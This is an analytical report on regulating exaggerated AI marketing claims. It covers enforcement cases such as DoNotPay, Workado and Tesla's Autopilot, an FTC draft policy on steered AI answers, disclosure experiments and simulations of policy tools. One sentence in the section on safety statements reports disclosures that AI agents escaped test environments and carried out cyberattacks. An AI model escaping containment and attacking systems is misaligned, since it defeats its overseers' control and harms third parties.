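In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. They involved a "robot lawyer", a tool that could write fake reviews, and three schemes that sold supposedly AI-powered online shops. Many more cases followed. The table shows two FTC software cases from this period, a third FTC case about a marketing service, two SEC cases and one from Texas.

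| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its chatbot could replace a human lawyer | It had not tested the chatbot against lawyers' work and employed no lawyers | $193,000; notice to past subscribers; evidence for any such claim in future |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was "98 percent" accurate | 53% accuracy in independent tests on general text | Evidence for future claims; emails to customers; four yearly reports to the FTC |
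| Cox Media Group and two partners (FTC, 2026) | An AI tool listened to conversations through smart devices to target advertisements | They had no such tool and resold email lists from data brokers | $930,000, meant for refunds; no further misrepresentation of their services |
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | It used clients' data and AI to choose investments | It admitted to SEC examiners that it had not used the data | $225,000 penalty |
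| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | Order not to break the law again; no fine |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Its medical summaries had a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | State investigators judged the figure likely to be inaccurate | Disclosure of how it calculates such figures, or an outside audit; no fine |

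All six cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the evidence. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure.

The evidence against Workado is the strongest of the six because someone tested its detector and found it little more accurate than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the detector to work only on academic writing, although it sold it for general use, so the 98% figure might have been roughly right for students' essays. The evidence against Pieces is weaker, and a hospital could not easily have gathered better. It would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no serious errors to be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000. Because a claim can be too precise for a customer to test, the duty to explain the calculation is useful even if it cannot settle whether the figure was right.

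The SEC could bring its case against Delphia more easily because its staff routinely examine investment advisers. The FTC has no such programme for software companies, but it can demand a company's evidence for its claims. In several recent AI cases, the FTC has alleged that sellers lacked support for their claims, rather than that the claims were false, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

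DLA Piper, a law firm, counted 13 FTC cases on AI washing from 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The counts probably differ because of how broadly each source defines AI washing, since some cases are ordinary get-rich-quick schemes that mention AI in their advertising.

### Small penalties and new names

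The penalties are small, and a first offence may cost nothing. Workado's announced terms include no payment. But once the FTC had approved the order, each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, so the order mainly deters Workado from reoffending. Even the $930,000 from Cox and its partners depended on their agreement. DLA Piper explains that without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win one case before the agency and then another in federal court to get any money. The FTC made the orders against Cox and its partners final on 27 August 2026 (FTC, 2026).

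Air AI, which promised small businesses large earnings from its services, accepted an $18 million judgment in March 2026. The company and its owners could not pay, so they owe only $50,000, according to the FTC. The more serious penalty is a ban on marketing business opportunities. The owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders, one of the online-shop schemes in the original sweep, accepted a similar ban in May 2025 and had to hand over assets for refunds, the FTC reports.

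A ban on a person is harder to escape than publicity about a company. When customers of a scheme called Passive Scaling demanded refunds and sued, its operator renamed it FBA Machine and began advertising "AI-powered" tools, according to the FTC's complaint. The operators of another scheme, Ascend Ecom, had used at least seven other names since 2021. A useful blacklist of AI sellers would therefore have to name their owners.

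The publicity itself may not hurt established companies much. In older advertising cases, investors hardly reacted when the FTC announced a complaint together with its settlement, as it later did with DoNotPay, Workado and Cox.

### The withdrawn Rytr order

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 AI order that had banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. The two Republican commissioners had voted against the case. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and President Trump, in his AI Action Plan, told the agency to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

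The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons as well. The original complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing, that it knew customers were deceiving anyone, or that any fake review had appeared. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. The order argues that the complaint's theory could also make pencil and printer manufacturers liable.

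The cancellation has little bearing on exaggerated claims, because nobody had accused Rytr of overstating what its product could do. The same document says companies should still be held accountable for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do, and cites DoNotPay as an example. The FTC also continues to pursue suppliers that write the deceptive material themselves. It charged Cox's two smaller partners with giving Cox the means to mislead customers. DLA Piper considers that charge a traditional use of the doctrine that the agency had stretched in Rytr's case.

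### California and Tesla's "Autopilot"

Tesla is the clearest example of a company changing its language. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to advertising that described trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* reports that, according to the DMV, the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla made the claims and still could not.

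Unlike the companies that settled, Tesla had a five-day hearing. An administrative law judge found "Autopilot" misleading and wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The California decision shows that vague claims, even a product's name, can count as misleading, although a judge in the Cruise case dismissed investors' complaints about the phrase "fully driverless".

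A judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* reports that the department accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the company would keep its dealer licence. Tesla had earlier dropped the term "Full Self-Driving Capability", acknowledging that drivers had to supervise the system.

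Tesla kept the name "Autopilot" for more than two years after the DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, until it faced losing a month of sales. Publicity alone therefore does not explain the change. Few AI companies need a licence that an authority could suspend in the same way.

### Are safety statements next?

AI developers also make claims about how safe their products are. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In mid-October a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had demanded information from the two companies about potential violations of consumer-protection law (CBS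 News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told the public about safety with what they knew. But neither the agency nor Curi's source said that safety statements were the target, so reports that the FTC is examining those statements go further than the evidence. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

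### Have the AI cases deterred anyone else?

The agencies' announcements and the law firms' reviews count the cases and describe what each offender agreed to do, but they don't measure whether other companies toned down their claims afterwards. A growing number of cases might mean that exaggeration is spreading, that regulators are trying harder, or only that more advertisements mention AI.

Johnson could measure deterrence because OSHA had a threshold that left publicity partly to chance, and because its inspectors kept visiting other workplaces. Researchers studying AI claims have neither advantage, although archived web pages could partly replace the inspections. They could record the claims that Workado's closest competitors made on their websites before and after April 2025, and compare them with those of similar software companies that do not sell detectors. If the competitors removed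 more accuracy figures than the comparison companies did, the case probably had some effect. Researchers would then have to test the products to find out whether the deleted figures were false, because the case could also have deterred companies from publishing true ones.

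## What does each tool cost, and what side effects does it have?

A simulation can assign each tool a cost, but in real markets governments mostly estimate what firms spend on tests, labels and paperwork. Researchers have to look for the other effects. For example, if a case over misleading AI claims frightens honest companies into deleting true accuracy figures, buyers lose information, but nobody records the loss.

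### Who pays

| Tool | Public budget | Honest firms | Offending firms | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | Writing rules, inspections | Tests, labels, paperwork | The same, plus lost sales | Time spent reading |
| Buyer education | Courses, campaigns | Lost sales if buyers distrust true claims | Lost sales | Time spent learning |
| Reputational sanctions | Investigations, publicity | Lost sales if buyers blame the whole industry | Lost customers, dearer credit | Little |

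Much of what offenders lose goes to other people or businesses, so it is not a loss to society. A refund returns money to the people who overpaid, and a customer who leaves one vendor usually buys from another. Society does lose the time that lawyers and testers spend, and it also loses when buyers become suspicious and pass up good purchases.

Disclosure puts most of its costs on firms. When the US Food and Drug Administration introduced the modern nutrition label in 1993, it expected food processors to spend $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion on it over 20 years. Sugar is cheap to measure, and the total is small for an industry that sells hundreds of billions of dollars of food a year.

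Environmental claims cost more to prove. The European Commission estimated that, under its proposed Green Claims Directive, supporting a simple claim would cost about €500, a claim about a product's whole environmental footprint about €8,000, and a claim about a company's footprint up to €54,000. Firms that made no green claims would have paid nothing, so the total cost depended on how many firms were willing to pay to make them.

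Education is cheap per person but has to reach many people. In Kaiser and colleagues' review, the financial-education programmes that reported their costs spent an average of about $60 per participant, with a median of about $23. A short video costs almost nothing to show, but it uses viewers' time. If 100 million adults watched a three-minute lesson like the one in Burke and colleagues' fraud trial, they would spend five million hours, worth $100 million at $20 an hour. The effect of a single lesson had disappeared after six months, so people might have to watch it every year.

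Sellers can also outspend educators. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about $670 million a year went to financial education for Americans, or roughly $2 per resident, while companies spent $17 billion a year, or roughly $54 per resident, marketing financial products to them.

The cost of investigating a case has to be inferred from the FTC's budget and staffing. In 2024 the agency had about $425 million and some 1,300 staff, or around $330,000 per employee including offices and computers. If a case took two people a year, which is only an assumption, it would cost about $650,000. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and Workado nothing, so cases like these don't recover their costs. They are worth bringing only if they protect later buyers or deter other firms. Publicising a finished case adds very little to the cost.

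### Why fixed costs weigh on small firms

A laboratory charges the same to test a product whether its maker sells a hundred or a million. The cost per customer is

c = kF/N

where F is the price of one test, k the number of tests a year and N the number of customers.

Suppose a rule makes vendors of invoice-reading software test their accuracy claims after every major update. If each test costs $20,000 and there are three major updates a year, every vendor that advertises an accuracy figure pays $60,000 a year. That is $3 per customer for a vendor with 20,000 customers, but $300 per customer for a vendor with 200, or 30% of its revenue if a subscription costs $1,000 a year.

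Suppose customers will pay $50 more for software with a verified figure. Testing is then worthwhile only for vendors with more than 1,200 customers. The small vendor won't publish a figure even if its software is the best on the market, and customers who have learned to distrust vendors without one will assume its software is among the worst.

Exempting small firms from disclosure rules spares them the burden but leaves their buyers without the rules' protection. Negotiations over the Green Claims Directive broke down partly over the treatment of very small firms. In technology, an exemption would cover many start-ups, which fines and bad publicity deter least. A shared test is probably better. If a public body or trade association built one set of test invoices and ran every vendor's software on it, most of the cost would be paid once. Spot checks, like the EPA's on cars, would also save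 money.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

In laboratory experiments, people who had to disclose a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake in what others decided, sometimes gave more biased advice than people who kept it secret. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported the best-known result, from a game about jars of coins, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

Cain's dissertation describes a version with 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their estimates were to its value. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and gave an estimator written advice. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in half of the treatments with this conflict of interest, a note about it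 appeared in large bold type directly under the advice.

| What the adviser was paid for | Was the estimator told? | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 |

The jars held $18.16 on average, and advisers with no conflict of interest guessed slightly less. Compared with their advice, an undisclosed conflict raised estimates by $3.68 and a disclosed one raised them by $7.68. Estimators discounted the advice, but by too little. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that disclosure left advisers with more money and estimators with less. A later experiment, in which people guessed the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh, had similar results.

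*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel that misleading someone is fairer once that person has been warned. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed, because a smaller group of advisers became more restrained after disclosure, fearing that listeners would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, since participants judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

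Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and his co-authors describe a game in which people chose between two dice with different prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse die. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of choosers followed the advice if the adviser's interest was not disclosed, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made choosers trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came privately from someone else, when people chose out of the adviser's sight, and when they had time to think.

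Other experiments found no such harm. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advisers.

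Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these favourable experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so everyone could see who had lied once it was revealed. In the coin game the range was wide, so a high figure could have been an honest mistake. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is persuasive and applies well to technology claims. A salesperson who promises "human-level" performance can always plead enthusiasm, an excuse that isn't available for a false claim of 98% on a named test.

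In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added advisers' reputations to the coin-jar game. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A second opinion helped in the 2011 experiments, but apparently only if both advisers' interests were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased and the two opinions arrived together.

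Disclosure can hurt honest advisers too. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments on advisers who gave good advice but still had to declare a conflict, and calls the resulting damage the "disclosure penalty". Sometimes disclosure has no effect. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal in which telling reviewers about authors' conflicts did not affect how they rated the manuscripts.

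Nearly all the evidence of harm comes from games in which students or online volunteers played for small sums, so it shows that disclosure can backfire but gives little indication of how often it does. It also concerns disclosures of an adviser's motive, such as the note under the coin-jar advice, which left the estimator to guess how much to subtract. A sugar warning or a local energy cost describes the product itself, so nobody has to work out a correction. The experiments are therefore a reason to be careful with rules that make consultants reveal commissions from software vendors, but a much weaker reason to doubt rules that require a tested accuracy figure.

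### Boilerplate and overload

Many technology disclosures resemble a warning about motive more than a measurement. For example, a notice that an AI product "can make mistakes" does not include how many it makes. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. For the US population, then 281 million, the suggestion was either 422 million or 141 million. One group learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, a second that it came from someone who wanted a low one, and a third that it was random. A fourth group got a vague notice modelled on those of financial firms. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and no version of the warning had a significant effect.

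Both the specific warnings and the vague one failed, so clearer wording would not have been enough. But the students, unlike a buyer with a pilot result or an independent test, had no better source to consult.

Buyers often don't read the notice. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, which would cost the country about $781 billion in lost time. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed shoppers on the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

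Documents that nobody reads still cost money to write, and they can protect the seller, who may later argue that the customer was told. Overload is less of a problem when the disclosure is a single symbol, like Chile's warnings, although each new symbol competes for attention with those already on the package. It is also less of a problem when a specialist reads on behalf of others. A hospital's purchasing team may read 20 pages of test results that would be useless to a patient.

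### Harm to innocent competitors

In September 2015 the US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal reduced US sales by other German carmakers (BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart) by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion.

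Three effects contributed to that figure. Some buyers turned away from diesel, which hurt every firm that sold diesel cars. Some bought another German car instead of a Volkswagen, which helped Volkswagen's German rivals. The largest effect was a loss of faith in German cars in general, which the researchers linked to more negative remarks about the other German brands on social media. To separate the three effects, they had to model what people would have bought without the scandal, so the total is less certain than a count of lost sales. The general finding that buyers punished firms for sharing Volkswagen's nationality is more credible than the exact figure.

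Those competitors were not all blameless. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American allegations that its own diesels had cheated emissions tests, though it did not admit them. Some of the suspicion of Mercedes that looked unfair may therefore have been reasonable.

AI companies share a label, just as German carmakers do. A hospital that buys one bad "AI-powered" product may refuse to consider the next. That caution would be sensible if most such products were bad, but if only a few were, the hospital could miss useful ones. Regulators can limit the damage by publishing exactly what was false. A notice that Workado's AI detector scored 53% on general text gives buyers reason to doubt that product and its accuracy figure, while a general warning about AI detectors would hurt every firm that sells one.

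### False accusations and new names

Publicity can also harm a firm over something it did not do. In November 1986 the American television programme *60 Minutes* featured drivers who said that their Audi 5000s had accelerated on their own. In 1989 US safety officials concluded that drivers had mostly pressed the wrong pedal. By then Audi had lost many American customers, and the finding did not bring them back. Its American sales fell from about 74,000 in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991, though a recession, a weaker dollar and new Japanese luxury brands account for some of the decline.

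A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. A journalist who tests a program on the wrong kind of data may report that the company lied, when the advertised figure was accurate for the use it described. A regulator that lets the company explain its test before publication would catch many such errors, but false claims would stay in circulation longer. The company's reply also needs to be as prominent as the accusation, and news outlets have little reason to make it so.

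Guilty firms, meanwhile, can shed a bad reputation by changing their names. In *Names and Reputations* (2011), Ryan McDevitt studied Illinois plumbing companies, which, like car repair shops, sell a credence good. Companies whose complaint record was one standard deviation worse than average were more than twice as likely to change their names, while long-established companies were less likely to do so. The FTC's cases against sellers of "AI-powered" shops include similar name changes, but McDevitt's data suggest that firms other than swindlers also regularly respond to complaints this way.

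A company can exaggerate just by changing its name. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found that when companies took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999, their shares gained about 74% relative to the market over ten days, whether or not they did much business online. After the crash, share prices rose when companies removed ".com" from their names, and neither group had to change its products.

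When offenders change their names, the harm from reputational sanctions shifts to honest firms. If any start-up might be an old offender under a new name, customers will trust start-ups less and established brands more, including those that exaggerate.

### Greenhushing

Greenhushing is when a firm keeps quiet about true environmental achievements because it fears being challenged. To measure it, researchers need to know what the firm does and what it says, and then show why it said so little. Most studies do only part of this.

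*Greenhushing* (Xavier Font and colleagues, 2017) compared sustainability audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites, and found that the owners mentioned only 30% of their green practices. The comparison is sound for those 31 businesses, but it is less clear that fear explains the other 70%. A guesthouse may leave its boiler off its website because guests are more interested in the bedrooms.

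The most quoted figure comes from South Pole, a company that sells climate advice and carbon credits. It surveyed 1,200 firms in 2022, and nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets said they did not plan to publicise them. The sample was large, but firms were reporting their own intentions to a company with an interest in the subject, and the finding concerns targets rather than achievements. Neither study compared firms before and after a new rule, so neither shows that laws against greenwashing cause silence. Europe's ban on vague green claims could allow such a comparison if researchers recorded what firms did as well as what they advertised.

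For AI claims, the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from Pao and colleagues' advice to avoid technical terms that a court could check. Firms may keep quiet about AI not because they fear a lawsuit but because mentioning it puts customers off, as it did in the health-insurance experiment.

A rule has worked when a firm withdraws a figure it could never have supported, so silence is harmful only if the missing claim was true and useful. To find this kind of hushing, a researcher could obtain the test results that vendors give to business customers under contract and check whether the good ones disappear from public advertising after a case like Workado's.

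### Should officials decide what is accurate?

Whoever judges whether a claim about AI is false may end up ruling on what counts as a correct answer. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in draft in July, is a concrete example of this danger. It covers how companies shape their systems' answers, while the agency's earlier AI cases were about what companies said about their products.

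The FTC argues in its draft policy statement that AI companies' marketing has told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. Consumers rely on this, and accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, according to a figure quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The FTC therefore considers that a company misleads consumers if it secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the draft separates this steering from hallucinations, which are unintended errors. A company can reduce its risk by clearly disclosing what it has told the system to prioritise.

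The proposal also targets state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how deception law applies when a state requires companies to alter truthful outputs. In its announcement, the FTC names Colorado's AI law as one that appears to force such changes, and in the draft it argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that developers could then face conflicting state and federal requirements, because obeying the state would be no defence against the FTC.

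The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and two other groups asked the agency to withdraw the draft (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease from labelled cases. It is vaguer for one that ranks job applicants, and they call it incoherent for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole, because developers have to choose which answers to reward and there is no unaltered version to compare with. They argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers those choices. They say an agency would cause outrage if it required newspapers to confess their ideological aims, and that a later administration could use the same power over chatbots' answers about vaccines or climate science.

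They also argue that the FTC doesn't meet its own standard. In the draft, the FTC reminds companies that they need evidence for their claims, but it cites no survey of what consumers expect from AI. The 90% figure doesn't show what they expect, since people may accept an answer unchecked for convenience, whatever they believe about the company's aims. Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, supports action against express claims that a test could disprove, but he also wants the agency to have evidence before it treats a claim as implied.

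The free-market R Street Institute agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws is harmful. But in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) object that the agency would repeat Colorado's mistake. To enforce the policy, they argue, officials would have to compare each company's stated ideology with its code and its system's answers, and decide whether the system represented that ideology properly. Purnell and Thierer compare chatbots to video games, which may promote political values without announcing them, and point out that independent tests and reviews already help users detect bias. The comparison with games is imperfect, because people rarely rely on them for facts about medicine or money.

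In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the industry to complain that the draft does not clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "best output".

Both commissioners who voted on the draft approved its publication, and the comment period ended on 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not be binding law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls policy statements an agency's least binding form of guidance, but still advises clients to review their AI tools and disclosures in light of the draft. The draft may therefore change what companies do even if the agency never adopts it.

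The critics are right about the chatbot's general accuracy, which no agreed test measures, but their objection does not apply to every kind of secret steering. If a company instructed its shopping assistant to recommend whichever products earned it a commission, and told users that the advice was impartial, the written instruction would prove the deception without officials having to decide which product was best. The joint comment itself suggests that a rule requiring companies to publish such instructions might survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and nobody has to state a belief.

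The same groups support the FTC's cases against Workado and DoNotPay, where the agency asked what evidence each company had for its own claims. Answering that question still takes technical judgement, since someone must decide whether a test on academic essays supports a claim about all writing. But the company chose the claim and can avoid the dispute by stating exactly what it tested.

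## Which tool does best when they are compared directly?

Most research on these tools covers one tool in one market, which makes the results hard to compare. For example, a fall in sugar purchases and a fall in a share price have no common scale. A fair ranking requires testing each tool on the same firms and buyers. Only one study appears to have done this for exaggerated AI claims, and it used simulated firms and buyers. Experiments with real people have compared some of the tools in other markets.

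### A simulated market for AI claims

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, ranked the tools using an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated firms and consumers follow set rules and react to one another. The paper also includes a statistical study of Chinese listed companies, which found that firms obtained fewer green patents when their competitors made more vague statements about AI. That study did not evaluate any policy, so the ranking comes only from the simulation.

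The simulated market has 200 firms and 1,000 consumers and runs for 200 periods. Firms start with random amounts of technical ability, money and reputation. Each period, a firm either invests in real AI, which costs 15% of its revenue and improves its product, or only advertises AI, which costs less and does not improve the product. The firm also decides how much to spend on green innovation, which reduces its profit now and pays off about four years later.

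Consumers first judge firms by what those firms disclose about their AI. As they use the products, consumers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising an estimate as evidence arrives, and they switch to competitors if a firm's products keep falling short. Firms then adjust their choices for the next period based on their profits and market share.

At the start, 10% of firms are AI washing. Without any policy, the share rises to 44% by period 75 and settles at about 45%, because exaggeration pays until consumers notice, and other firms copy it. Li and colleagues then tested three policies:

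- Under stronger supervision of disclosure, authorities inspect firms every ten periods, fine offenders half of that period's profit and publish the violations.
- Under better consumer recognition, consumers learn 50% faster, which stands for investor education and information services.
- Under reputational sanctions, a credit rating and a blacklist lower the prices that offenders can charge for the next five periods and make it harder for them to win good customers.

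| Policy | AI-washing firms at the end | Cost index | Welfare gain | Welfare gain per 100 cost units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Stronger disclosure supervision | 28.3% | 100 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Better consumer recognition | 18.2% | 65 | 42.3 | 65.1 |
| Reputational sanctions | 12.4% | 80 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| All three | 7.8% | 140 | 64.9 | 46.4 |

The cost index sets the cost of supervision at 100. The welfare gain runs from 0 for the market without any policy to 100 for an ideal market with no AI washing. The last column is the gain divided by the cost.

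### Fewest offenders or best value

All three policies together leave the fewest AI-washing firms and produce the largest welfare gain. Per unit of cost, however, consumer recognition and reputational sanctions are nearly tied for first, well ahead of the full package. Supervision alone costs more than either of those two policies and achieves less.

For a government, the welfare gained per unit of added cost matters more than the average. Moving from consumer recognition to reputational sanctions adds 9.4 points of welfare for 15 more units of cost, or 63 points per 100 units. Moving from reputational sanctions to the full package adds another 13.2 points for 60 more units, or only 22 points per 100 units. The full package is therefore worth choosing over reputational sanctions only if a point of welfare is worth at least 4.5 units of cost.

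Even that may make the package look better than it is. Separately, the three policies would cost 245 units, and Li and colleagues do not explain why they cost only 140 together. If the package also cost 245 units, the last 13.2 points would cost 165 units instead of 60.

The paper describes the three policies as reinforcing one another, but its figures suggest that they partly duplicate each other. Supervision cuts the share of AI-washing firms to 63% of its original level, recognition to 40% and reputational sanctions to 28%. If each kept the same proportional effect when combined with the others, the three together would leave

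45% × 0.63 × 0.40 × 0.28 ≈ 3.2%

of firms AI washing, less than half of the 7.8% in the simulation. The paper's recommendations also favour pairing better recognition with reputational sanctions. The researchers report no simulation of that pair.

### Assumptions behind the ranking

The supervision policy is a poor test of mandatory disclosure because, unlike Chile's food law, it gives consumers no label or measured figure. It consists of inspections, fines and published violations, so it already includes some reputational punishment. The fine is also small, since half of one period's profit every ten periods averages 5% of profit even if inspectors catch every offender. A larger fine or more frequent inspections might have moved supervision up the ranking.

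The reputational policy, on the other hand, punishes firms "identified" as AI washing. The model leaves out the hardest part, which is how anyone identifies them and how often an honest firm is blacklisted by mistake. By the deterrence condition set out earlier, a blacklist that caught one offender in four would deter only a quarter as much as one that caught them all.

The size of the punishment is unclear too. The blacklist increases the discount on an offender's prices "by 20%", which could mean that the model's usual 10% discount rises to either 12% or 30%. A product that should sell for $100 would then sell for either $88 or $70.

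Even in the market described as having no policy, offenders lose about 5% of their customers every period. The simulation therefore compares stronger reputational penalties with weaker ones, and cannot show how a market with such penalties differs from one without them.

The model's most generous assumption favors consumer recognition. Simulated consumers learn a product's true quality by using it, and the policy only speeds up that learning. With a credence good, using the product may teach them very little. Faster learning in the model never makes consumers doubt an honest firm, but the greenwashing lesson tested in Ireland did.

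The paper also reports conflicting numbers. Li and colleagues raised consumers' learning rate from 0.20 to 0.30 in both the policy comparison and a separate test of how sensitive the model is to its settings, but the share of AI-washing firms was 18.2% in the comparison and 33.2% in the test. If the higher figure is right, consumer recognition does worse than supervision, and the ranking changes.

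Another sensitivity test raised the share of customers that offenders lose each period from 5% to 8%. The resulting share of AI-washing firms is 15% in the text but 30.4% in the table. Neither figure directly contradicts the 12.4% for reputational sanctions, because that policy changed prices instead.

Some of the timing is also hard to believe. A period is a financial year in the text, but 200 periods cover 20 years in the table of settings. Without any policy, an AI-washing firm survives for an average of 80 periods. A firm that lost 5% of its customers each period and won no new ones would have less than 2% of them left after 80 periods.

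Li and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times and got similar results each time. That rules out luck but does not test the assumptions, which were the same in every run. They also assumed the costs, without breaking them down into inspectors, courses or anything else a government could price. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of what any of these policies would achieve in a real market.

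One sensitivity test points to an option outside the three tools. Halving the money a firm saves by AI washing reduced the share of offenders to about 32%, nearly as much as supervision did. Making real AI cheaper to adopt would have that effect without anyone having to detect a false claim.

### When buyers cannot read a true certificate

In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) instead assume that users often cannot tell how reliable an AI product is even after using it. In their mathematical model, two firms each choose between a basic product and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to run. A firm with the more reliable product can buy a certificate that is always true, but only some users understand it.

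On average, users see the reliable product's advantage as

λv − ℓ

where λ (lambda) is the share of users who understand the certificate, v is the value to each user of the errors avoided, and ℓ is the cost to each user of the slower service. Everyone notices the delay, but only the fraction λ takes the reliability into account when choosing.

Suppose a more reliable legal-research tool would save each user $10 a month in errors, but its slowness costs them $3 and it costs $2 a month more to run. If every user understood the certificate, the average perceived advantage would be $7. If only one in five does, the average perceived advantage is 0.2 × $10 − $3 = −$1, so the tool looks worse than its competitor even though it is better.

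In the model, the reliable firm charges t + (Δ + 2c)/3 and wins a market share of (3t + Δ − c)/(6t), where Δ is the perceived advantage, c is the extra running cost and t is the strength of users' attachment to a familiar provider. The table sets t at $5.

| | One in five understand (λ = 0.2) | Four in five understand (λ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived advantage | −$1 | $5 |
| Price of the reliable tool | $6 | $8 |
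| Price of the basic tool | $6 | $4 |
| Market share of the reliable tool | 40% | 60% |
| Reliable firm's profit per user in the market | $1.60 | $3.60 |

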